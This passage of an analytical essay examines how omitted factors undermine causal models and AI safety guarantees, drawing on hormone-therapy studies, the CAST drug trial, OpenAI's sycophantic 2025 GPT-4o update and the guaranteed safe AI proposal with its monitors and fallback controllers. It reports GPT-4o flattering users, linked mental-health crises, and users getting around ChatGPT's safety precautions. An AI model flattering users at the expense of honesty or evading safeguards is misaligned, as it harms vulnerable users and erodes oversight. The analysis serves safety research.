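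That inspector should have been more careful, for two reasons. First, at the upper end of the pooled interval, 0.84, the E-value is only 1.7. Second, several weak factors together can bias a result as much as one strong factor. Suppose hormone users differed from other women in ten independent ways, such as diet, exercise and income, each with a and b of only 1.3. One such factor can change the relative risk by a factor of at most 1.3 × 1.3 / 1.6 = 1.056, but ten can change it by a factor of 1.056¹⁰, or about 1.7, enough to explain away the nurses' result. The E-value formula allows for this because a and b then describe all ten factors together, but a reader who considers the factors one at a time will find 2.7 too reassuring.

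However, much of the disagreement seems to have had a different cause. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones. In the trials, heart attacks rose in the first years of treatment and the relative risk then fell, so most of the women in the observational studies had already got through the dangerous period.

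An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two groups of 1,000 women are identical at the start. In each group, 50 women are vulnerable to heart attacks and the others never have one. Without hormones, 20% of the vulnerable women who haven't had a heart attack have their first each year. Hormones raise this rate to 60% in the first year and have no effect afterwards.

| | Hormones | No hormones |
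|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Vulnerable women who haven't had one | 20 | 40 |
| Heart attacks in year 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Heart attacks over both years | 34 | 18 |

A study that starts at the beginning of year 2 and enrols only women who haven't had a heart attack will find that hormone users have half the risk, although hormones prevented no heart attacks and nearly doubled the total number. An inspector who looked for a trait that made women both more likely to take hormones and less likely to have a heart attack wouldn't find one, because the groups started out the same. The harm is missing from the data because it happened before the study began. VanderWeele and Ding warn that the E-value doesn't address this kind of error, which statisticians call selection bias.

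In 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. Their results were much closer to those of the Women's Health Initiative trial. They traced much of the original gap between the two studies to timing, including how long after menopause women started hormones and how long researchers followed them afterwards. The Women's Health Initiative's own observational study also agreed with the trial on heart disease once researchers accounted for how long women had been taking hormones.

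Another trial, of women who already had coronary disease, shows the same pattern over time. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports 1.52 times the risk in the first year, 0.67 times in the fourth and fifth years, and 0.99 overall. Early heart attacks may have removed the most vulnerable women from the treated group, as in the example, so the lower risk in later years doesn't prove that hormones eventually protect the heart.

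Timing may not explain all of the disagreement between the trials and the observational studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covered 26 trials and 47 observational studies, found that the women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease than those in the observational studies. Part of the disagreement could therefore be a real difference in how hormones affect different women. The observational studies weren't wrong about everything, since both kinds of study found that hormones increase the risk of blood clots in the veins.

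Inspection works better than the bound in this case. A careful reader of the observational studies' enrolment descriptions could have noticed that the studies began too late, without needing to discover a new biological mechanism. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* recommends imagining the trial that would answer the question, the "target trial", and designing the study to match it. An auditor could do the same with a world model by asking when the modellers started counting and who had already dropped out.

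### Hazards that the bound doesn't cover

The bounds apply only to omitted variables that distort the relationship between two listed ones. The ammonia at the water plant doesn't do this. Neither the operators nor the AI controller knows about it, so they don't change the dose on ammonia days. Its association with the dose is therefore zero, and leaving it out doesn't bias the estimated effect of the dose. An inspector could correctly show that one extra unit of chlorine in the dose adds one unit at the tap, and that no hidden variable could change this, but the water would still be unsafe on one day in 50.

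This limits the method's use in guaranteed safe AI. A sensitivity analysis can protect the claim that an action has a certain effect, but a safety specification usually caps the total probability of a bad outcome, which also depends on hazards unrelated to the action. The inspector would need a separate bound on those hazards, like the one for aircraft crashes, and can't calculate it without knowing what they are.

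The bounds also can't reveal an outcome that nobody listed. The Women's Health Initiative found the increase in strokes because its researchers counted strokes. If they had counted only heart attacks, no E-value for heart attacks would have revealed another harm. The water plant's model has the same gap. It predicts only the chlorine at the tap, but chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. Even a perfect estimate of how the dose affects chlorine at the tap wouldn't alert an inspector to that risk. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem unless somebody also records the right outcome. One randomized trial exposed the harm of certain heart-rhythm drugs because it counted deaths.

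## Heart-rhythm drugs and the GPT-4o update: when judging decisions also misses the effect

Watching what happens when people act on a model can also miss an omission. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the trial that counted deaths, enrolled its first patients in June 1987. Doctors were already prescribing two of the drugs it tested and kept seeing the patients afterwards, so each prescription got a simple decision review. Those reviews didn't reveal that the drugs were killing some of the patients. In 2025 OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on real users and still released a model with a serious fault.

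### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cite studies that linked these beats to a fourfold higher death rate. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, so many doctors believed the drugs would save lives.

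This was an informal causal model with one arrow from the drugs to the extra beats and another from the extra beats to death. The drugs did suppress the beats, but that would save lives only if the beats caused the deaths, and severe heart damage might cause both extra beats and sudden death. The model also had no arrow directly from the drugs to death, although the drugs could cause fatal rhythms.

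The missing mechanism was partly known. According to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), regulators recognised that the drugs made some patients' heart rhythm worse, but advertisements in medical journals played this down. Experiments by Restivo and colleagues suggest how the drugs could have this effect. Flecainide slows electrical signals, especially in heart muscle that is short of oxygen. A slow signal can travel around a loop and return to its starting point after the muscle there has recovered, so it triggers another beat and goes around again.

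### Counting deaths in two groups

CAST had three steps:

1. Patients took one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) until the researchers found one that removed at least 80% of the extra beats. Patients whose rhythm got worse, or who couldn't tolerate the drugs, left the study.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining patients either to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.
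3. They counted the deaths in each group, and an independent board reviewed the figures.

By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had reached the second step, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). As far as doctors could tell from heart recordings, the drugs were working in all 1,727.

The researchers had planned to test only for a benefit. Before there were any data, the board added a warning threshold for harm.

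| When | What the researchers counted | On the drugs | On placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| April 1989 | Deaths from any cause, encainide and flecainide | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |
| Final count | Deaths and cardiac arrests, encainide and flecainide | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

In September 1988 the board saw the two groups labelled only as X and Y. If the drugs had no effect, a split of at least 19 to 3 against them would happen by chance about once in 2,300 trials. The board decided there were too few deaths to act on and agreed to meet again in six months. This decision is easier to defend than it looks, because some reports hadn't arrived. The complete count for that date was 22 to 10, which would happen by chance about once in 40 trials and would not have crossed the threshold.

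The board stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. In the final count, 8.3% of patients on these drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3.5% on placebo. That is one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients, over an average of ten months.

### What a doctor could see

Suppose a doctor treats 20 patients like those in CAST for ten months. At the trial's rates, the chance of at least two deaths or cardiac arrests is 51% if the patients take the drugs and 15% if they don't. Two deaths would hardly look suspicious among people who had recently had heart attacks.

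The doctor also wouldn't know what death rate to expect. Only 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies. Anyone who compared patients on the drugs with patients in those earlier studies would have underestimated the harm.

The same mistake had already happened in a small 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide. Hampton (2015), in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*, recalls that nine of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. A split that uneven against the drug would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But Hampton's team was studying heart rhythm, which lorcainide improved, and the overall death rate of 10% was about what they expected. They decided the difference was probably due to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, and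 it appeared only in 1993, four years after CAST had stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. The trial had a comparison group and recorded deaths, but this didn't help because the researchers weren't looking for a difference in deaths.

A clinic that counted heart problems without separating out the deaths would not have noticed the harm either. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, added up new or worse chest pain, repeat heart attacks and sudden deaths in CAST. The totals were almost the same, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs may have turned episodes that patients would have survived into fatal ones, though the exact mechanism remains uncertain.

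CAST had a gap of this kind. Everyone took active drugs during the first step, so when deaths in that period seemed higher than expected, the researchers had no placebo group for comparison. When they continued the trial with moricizine alone, they gave some patients a placebo from the start. In the first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and three on placebo died. As in the studies of hormone therapy, some of the harm came before the original comparison began.

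National statistics were too coarse to show the problem. Maloney quotes the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by April 1989. If all of them had faced the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have caused nearly 10,000 deaths or cardiac arrests in ten months. The real number was probably lower, because doctors also prescribed the drugs for milder rhythm problems. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year from drugs of this general type. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) disputes such figures, because American death rates from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, even as sales of the drugs rose and then fell. That makes the highest estimates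 hard to believe, but a few thousand deaths a year from the drugs could easily have gone unnoticed in that trend.

Random assignment showed that the drugs were harmful without anyone having to understand why. But a result without a mechanism is hard to apply to other patients. The preliminary report said it was unknown whether the findings applied to other kinds of patient. In 2026 a review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argued that doctors had since extended the findings too far, to heart conditions that CAST never studied.

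### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had a comparison group from the beginning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company checked the new version before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
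| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, and some high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health | Didn't block the release |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

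None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own good. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made this research part of the release process.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. People in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI based its decision on the usage data rather than the testers' impressions.

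The A/B test was a weak check because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. If people like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on similar ratings will favour the more flattering model. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It later added that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

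An audit could have found this gap by comparing OpenAI's written rules for its models with its release tests. The rules, called the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it, even though Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Comparing lean-zip's modules with its theorems would likewise have shown that no theorem covered the archive module.

### Three days to notice, months to fix

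OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

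Decision review succeeded here, and much faster than in CAST, because the fault was visible in a single reply, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI could replace the model for all of them at once. Testing still failed, since the A/B test missed a fault that the public found in a weekend.

However, the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it had been in use since late March, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had both made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

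Meanwhile, some people talked to ChatGPT for hours a day and came to believe things that weren't true. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

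It is hard to tell how much of this harm ChatGPT caused. Many of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, and many heart patients would likewise have died even if they had not taken encainide. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would have included about seven such people, too few to show whether a new version made them worse, even if someone had checked.

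### Whether testing now catches it

After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and consider an extra trial phase with volunteers.

The tests seem to have helped with sycophancy, the fault OpenAI now knew about. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes company figures in which GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline measure of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The addendum also introduced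 a test for emotional reliance.

Evidence from outside the company is less encouraging. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises, in Korean, a study of 11 AI models that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters on each post had said yes, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In October 2026, *Why do large language models agree with users* (Sandle, 2026) still described the problem as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models.

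The Stanford researchers also ran an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more eager to use it again. This matters for decision review because if a harmful change makes users happier, more user ratings will only make a company more confident that the change was good.

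### How many harmless decisions are enough

OpenAI's experience raises the question of how large a test has to be. Suppose each decision has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n decisions all turn out harmless is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that is still plausible after such a record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for n above about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the 3/n rule to surgeons who report an operation with no complications so far.

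After 300 harmless decisions, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million harmless decisions. Showing that the water plant meets its limit of 1 in 10,000 per day would take 30,000 harmless days, or 82 years.

An AI system that makes millions of decisions a day can reach such numbers quickly. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which the model never tried to get around an automatic safeguard. If every task gave it an opportunity, the rule puts the rate of such attempts below about one in 18,000. But this bound applies only to tasks like those in the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

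A record that shows no harm also means little if nobody looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. OpenAI could have collected millions of thumbs-up ratings without learning anything about users' mental health.

Counting harmless decisions doesn't work when some harm would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug was harmless, so they added a comparison group.

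The smaller the harm, the larger the comparison group needed to detect it. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in deaths or cardiac arrests from 3.5% to 8.3%, as in CAST, a trial needs about 500 patients in each group. If the drugs had raised the rate only to 4%, it would need about 30,000 in each. That smaller rise would still mean 1,000 extra deaths or cardiac arrests among 200,000 patients.

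### Combining the model with the record

The 3/n rule uses only the harmless record and leaves out everything else people know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that analysts should use their other information too, and that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. Inspecting a world model is one way to get such information.

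The inspector at the water plant allowed a 1% chance that the model omits something as bad as the ammonia, which gave a daily risk of 0.00023, above the limit of 0.0001. Suppose the plant now tests the tap water every day. If there is ammonia on one day in 50, the chance of 54 good days in a row is 0.98^54, or 34%. After such a run, the 1% falls to

0.01 × 0.34 / (0.01 × 0.34 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.0034

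and the estimated daily risk is just under 0.0001. With the model, the inspector needs 54 good days instead of 82 years of them. The clean report from an AI reviewer lowered the 1% only to 0.44%, so less than two months of testing is worth more than the extra audit.

The calculation assumes that the inspector's 1% is about right and that the omitted hazard is as frequent as the ammonia. A hazard that strikes one day in 2,000 would exceed the limit fivefold and have a 97% chance of not showing up in 54 days.

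### When effects reveal an omission

Decision review can reveal an omission if the effect comes soon after the decision, people can attribute it to the decision, somebody records it, and it is frequent enough to appear among the cases they review. The discovery comes in time to help only if the effect is reversible or at least limited.

| | Ammonia, with daily tests at the tap | Heart drugs in ordinary practice | GPT-4o's obvious flattery | GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users |
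|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, the same day | No, over months | Yes, in the reply itself | Often not, over weeks or months |
| Attributable | Yes, to something in the water or the plant | No, such patients often die anyway | Yes | Only with a comparison group |
| Recorded | Yes | Yes, but without a comparison | Yes, by users who complained | Not at first |
| Frequent enough | Yes, within months | Not for a single doctor | Yes, within days | Not in a small test |
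| Reversible | Only if the test comes before people drink the water | No | Mostly | Not always |

People can improve some of these conditions. Random assignment lets them attribute an effect to its cause, as it did in CAST, and pooling records from many doctors or users makes rare effects easier to detect. Recording is harder to improve because somebody has to decide what to record, and they won't include a harm that nobody has thought of.

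Broad measures help with this. CAST's researchers counted deaths from any cause, which doesn't require a theory of how a drug might kill. The nearest equivalents for GPT-4o were the testers' impression that something felt off and users' complaints in their own words. Both picked up the flattery, which the more precise measures missed.

Slow and irreversible effects are harder to deal with. A company can limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users first, but a harm that takes months to develop won't appear in a week-long trial. And a trial like CAST can reveal a harm only if some people suffer it. About 37 more of its patients died or had a cardiac arrest than would have if everyone had taken the placebo. Far more people would have been harmed if doctors had kept prescribing the drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients, but the trial limited the harm only because each death affected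 one patient and the board could stop the trial before more died.

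## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and what its safeguards cover

The CAST board could learn from the first deaths because it still had time to stop the trial. Guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that might not leave that time, so a verifier checks each action against a world model before anyone carries it out. The proposal allows for an imperfect model by adding several safeguards, each of which covers only some of the model's omissions.

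### What the world model has to include

Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the safety specification. It can leave out details that don't matter for safety, such as the colour of the pump at the water plant. But people can only judge whether an effect matters if they know it exists. The water plant's model lacked ammonia even though nobody had decided to leave it out.

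The proposal ranks ways of building a world model from level 0 to level 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table is not part of the proposal's scale.

| Level | What the safety case relies on | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No world model, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data and design | Anything, with no text to inspect |
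| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Anything the training data didn't show |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have written, such as those in the scientific literature | Anything missing from both the data and the literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have "fully audited" | Anything the experts don't think of |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Facts about the starting conditions, such as what is in the river |
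| 5 | No world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Nothing, but few useful specifications hold in every possible world |

Level 3 is a model audit. "Fully audited" describes how carefully people examined the model, and they may still have missed something. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the ozone models four times, but the models still lacked the reactions on cloud particles. The level 2 test would not have revealed the omission either, because it compares a model with published ones, and those lacked the same reactions.

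Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even at level 4, a perfect model of physics is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They also doubt that people can write accurate enough models by hand for the proposal's most ambitious uses, in which an AI system deals directly with people, the economy or fragile ecosystems. AI would then have to help write the model, and the model's level (2, 3 or possibly 4) would depend on how thoroughly people audited it.

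### Leaving a variable free

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If every behaviour the model allows is safe, the real system is safe too. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be correct without specifying the actual temperature.

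Such a model can be built with nondeterminism, which lets a quantity take any value in a range without assigning probabilities to the values. The verifier must then show that a plan is safe for every value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both readably and accurately. The model would list what each person might do, and a plan would have to be safe whatever they did.

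The water plant's engineers could add a free variable L, an unexplained loss of chlorine anywhere between 0 and 1:

R = D − 0.5 × O − 0.3 − L + e

On a 20-degree day, the old dose of 2.4 no longer passes the verifier, because a loss of 1 would leave no chlorine at the tap. The dose must now be about 3.4. The ammonia uses up 0.8 and the warm pipes 0.2, so the new dose makes up for both, even though nobody has thought of either. This addresses the problem of omissions, because the engineers don't have to identify a cause to be protected from it.

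However, somebody has to choose the range for L. A pollutant that used up 1.5 would still make the water unsafe, and if L could take any value, no dose would pass. Choosing 1 as the upper limit means estimating how bad an unknown cause could be. The larger dose also produces more of the by-products that may cause cancer, and the model has no variable for those. Leaving a variable free covers an unlisted cause only if the cause acts through that variable and stays within its range.

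The same limit applies to a more ambitious example in Ammann's reply, a check on whether a virus can infect people. The model would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a whole body, and the check would reject any virus that might enter a cell. This caution would also rule out some useful gene therapies. But the check covers only harm that begins when a virus enters a human cell, so a virus that destroys crops would pass.

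Calling an overapproximation "sound" therefore assumes that it leaves out nothing that could make the outcome worse than the model allows, which is what the auditors are trying to establish.

### A stated error rate

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model. For example, they give a lower bound of (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one of n steps. If ε is 0.001, the model supports a guarantee of only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, over 1,000 steps.

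To keep the guarantee at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 300,000 error-free steps. A plant that chooses one dose a day would need about 820 years.

The formula also applies only if ε holds at each step given no earlier errors. Suppose the model will be wrong on exactly one of the next 1,000 days, and nobody knows which. Each day has a 0.001 chance of being that day, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 days without an error is zero, not the 37% the formula gives.

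When a variable is missing, the formula is more likely to be too pessimistic. The inspector allows a 1% chance that the river has an ammonia problem, which would make the model wrong on one day in 50. The average ε is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the formula guarantees 82% over 1,000 days. The actual chance that ammonia never makes the model wrong is about 99%, because there is a 99% chance that the river has no ammonia problem. But if it does have one, the model is almost certain to fail within the 1,000 days.

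The proposal doesn't explain how to find ε. Experts could estimate it, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that their figure for "everything else" would be too low. Researchers could also measure it, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent work on learning world models with a measurable error. A measured error rate is much better than a guess, but it applies only to conditions like those in the data, and an AI system that acts on the model may create different conditions.

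### Monitors, short horizons and fallback controllers

When a runtime monitor detects that observations don't match the model's predictions, a more cautious controller takes over. A monitor, like a free variable, can protect against a cause that nobody has named.

Suppose the plant's monitor raises an alarm whenever the chlorine at the tap is more than 0.3 (three standard deviations) below the prediction. If the model is right, the monitor will raise a false alarm about once every two years. If the warm pipes use up an extra 0.2 that the model leaves out, it will raise an alarm on about one day in six, and the water will be unsafe on one day in 44. The first alarm therefore has an 86% chance of coming while the water is still safe.

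Ammonia, by contrast, removes 0.8 at once, so the first alarm comes at the same time as the first unsafe water. A monitor can give early warning of an omission only when the omission causes small errors before large ones.

A monitor also responds only to what it measures, so one that measures chlorine at the tap will not raise an alarm about by-products, however high their levels rise.

The fallback has to be safe too because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can simply switch off a self-driving car's controller on the road. At the water plant, a fixed fallback dose of 3.2 would leave about 0.6 at the tap even on an ammonia day. But if engineers used the original world model to choose the smallest safe fallback dose, that dose would have no margin for ammonia. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues sensibly suggest a backup that relies on weaker assumptions about the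 surroundings than the main system does.

Another safeguard is to approve the AI's plans only for a short time. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simple baseline controller. The verifier only has to look about two steps ahead and show that the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. If it can't show this, the baseline controller takes over.

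Proofs over two steps are much easier than proofs over 1,000, and people can correct the model between approvals. But if nobody learns anything in between, 1,000 one-day approvals carry the same total risk as one approval for 1,000 days. A short horizon can also hide slow harm, since by-products that cause cancer over decades would pass a two-day check every time. The condition "could still bring the system back to safety" is checked against the model, which may have left out whatever makes recovery impossible.

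Ammann illustrates monitoring with a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound, but suggests that a monitor could detect when the real ball deviated from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

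This is a good use for a monitor, because the robot can compare prediction and result on every shot, and a mistake usually loses only a point. The developers also knew that the rubber was hard to model. The example is weaker evidence for how well a monitor would work in systems where the first mistake could be a disaster and nobody knows which part of the model is weak.

### Is it enough to write the assumptions down?

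Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, supports formal verification but thinks some AI researchers expect too much of it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, which is hard when the world is partly unknown. For example, scientists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into shapes, and they don't know what it does. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

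Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a proof that the design of its onboard software was correct, but no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, and that no model matches the world perfectly. She answers that a model can be conservative enough to give true guarantees without being exact. She also repeats the proposal's argument that every approach rests on assumptions, and that with this one they are at least written down. It isn't clear to her that this approach needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than others do.

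That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on testing alone. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Writing assumptions down also helps, as it did with Chapar's false assumption about the network. Unwritten assumptions remain a problem for both approaches, though people are probably less likely to mistake a test result for a guarantee.

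There is also historical evidence that explicit models can make a field much safer. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers presumably developed that theory partly by learning from the collapses.

Ammann thinks the approach best suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. These limits exclude many of the settings in which a model is most likely to lack something important, but not all of them. Reactor engineers, for example, understood the physics of their plants well, but their risk assessments generally left out a tsunami that could disable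 several reactors at once.

### When an optimiser uses up the margin

A model can omit a mechanism for years without causing harm if people leave a generous margin. Suppose the water plant's human operators always add a dose of 2.8 on a 20-degree day. The warm pipes use up an extra 0.2 that the model leaves out, but the expected level at the tap is still 0.8, and the chance of unsafe water is about one in a billion.

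An AI controller then takes over with instructions to use as little chlorine as the verifier will allow. It cuts the dose to 2.37, which according to the model just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. The real risk is now 1 in 23, because the controller has removed the margin that made the same omission harmless before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that leave out some of the things people care about. An AI system that keeps optimising such an objective will eventually make people worse off, and there is no limit to how much worse, if these conditions hold:

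1. People want more of every attribute, but all the attributes draw on limited resources.
2. For any level of benefit, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.
3. At least one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough.
4. The AI optimises completely, which means that its score gets as close as possible to the highest achievable one.

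Suppose the water plant has 10 units of money to divide between disinfection, which gets x, and removing by-products, which gets y. Each additional unit spent on either does less good than the one before, so we model the total benefit to people as ln x + ln y. The AI's objective includes only disinfection.

| Spent on disinfection | Spent on removing by-products | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
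| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the AI makes people better off, because the plant was spending too little on disinfection. After the halfway point it makes them worse off, and the benefit falls without limit as y approaches zero. The third condition makes this possible. If the law required the plant to spend at least 3 units on removing by-products, the AI would stop at 7 units for disinfection and 3 for by-product removal, and the benefit would be 3.04, still higher than at the start.

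The theorem is about objectives, so it doesn't apply directly to world models. The AI can't trade off ammonia levels against its objective, because it doesn't control the farmland. The theorem is more relevant to costly precautions that the model doesn't require, such as extra chlorine after heavy rain, because an optimiser has a reason to drop them.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by asking for safety specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by exceeding them. This helps, but the AI's task can also create pressure. In the chlorine example, the pressure came from the instruction to save chlorine, and the safety specification only determined where the AI stopped.

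Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to stop the AI from changing anything its objective leaves out, which they acknowledge is difficult when the list of omissions is long and unknown. The second is a decision review, in which people check the results at regular intervals and then revise the objective or switch the AI off. They prove that this can keep making people better off, provided that the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. However, people in their model can observe every attribute they care about, including the omitted ones, whereas OpenAI couldn't observe its users' mental health.

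### A missing rule in a game

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how planning can reveal an omission in a world model. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote programs to simulate a small chess-like game, and a planner used them to choose its moves. The description that GPT-5.4-mini received left out the rule that after 100 moves the player with more pieces wins.

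That rule decides only 2.5% of games in which both sides move at random, but about half of the games between competent planners. To be accepted, a program had to predict every move correctly in a sample of about 40 random games. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that N of them never show it is

(1 − r)^N

which is about 36% here. Nine of the 20 programs passed, and in all nine cases the rule had not come up in the sample. Planners that used these programs then scored 34.5% against opponents that used the true rules, where evenly matched players would score about 50%. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed, and the planners scored 47.1%.

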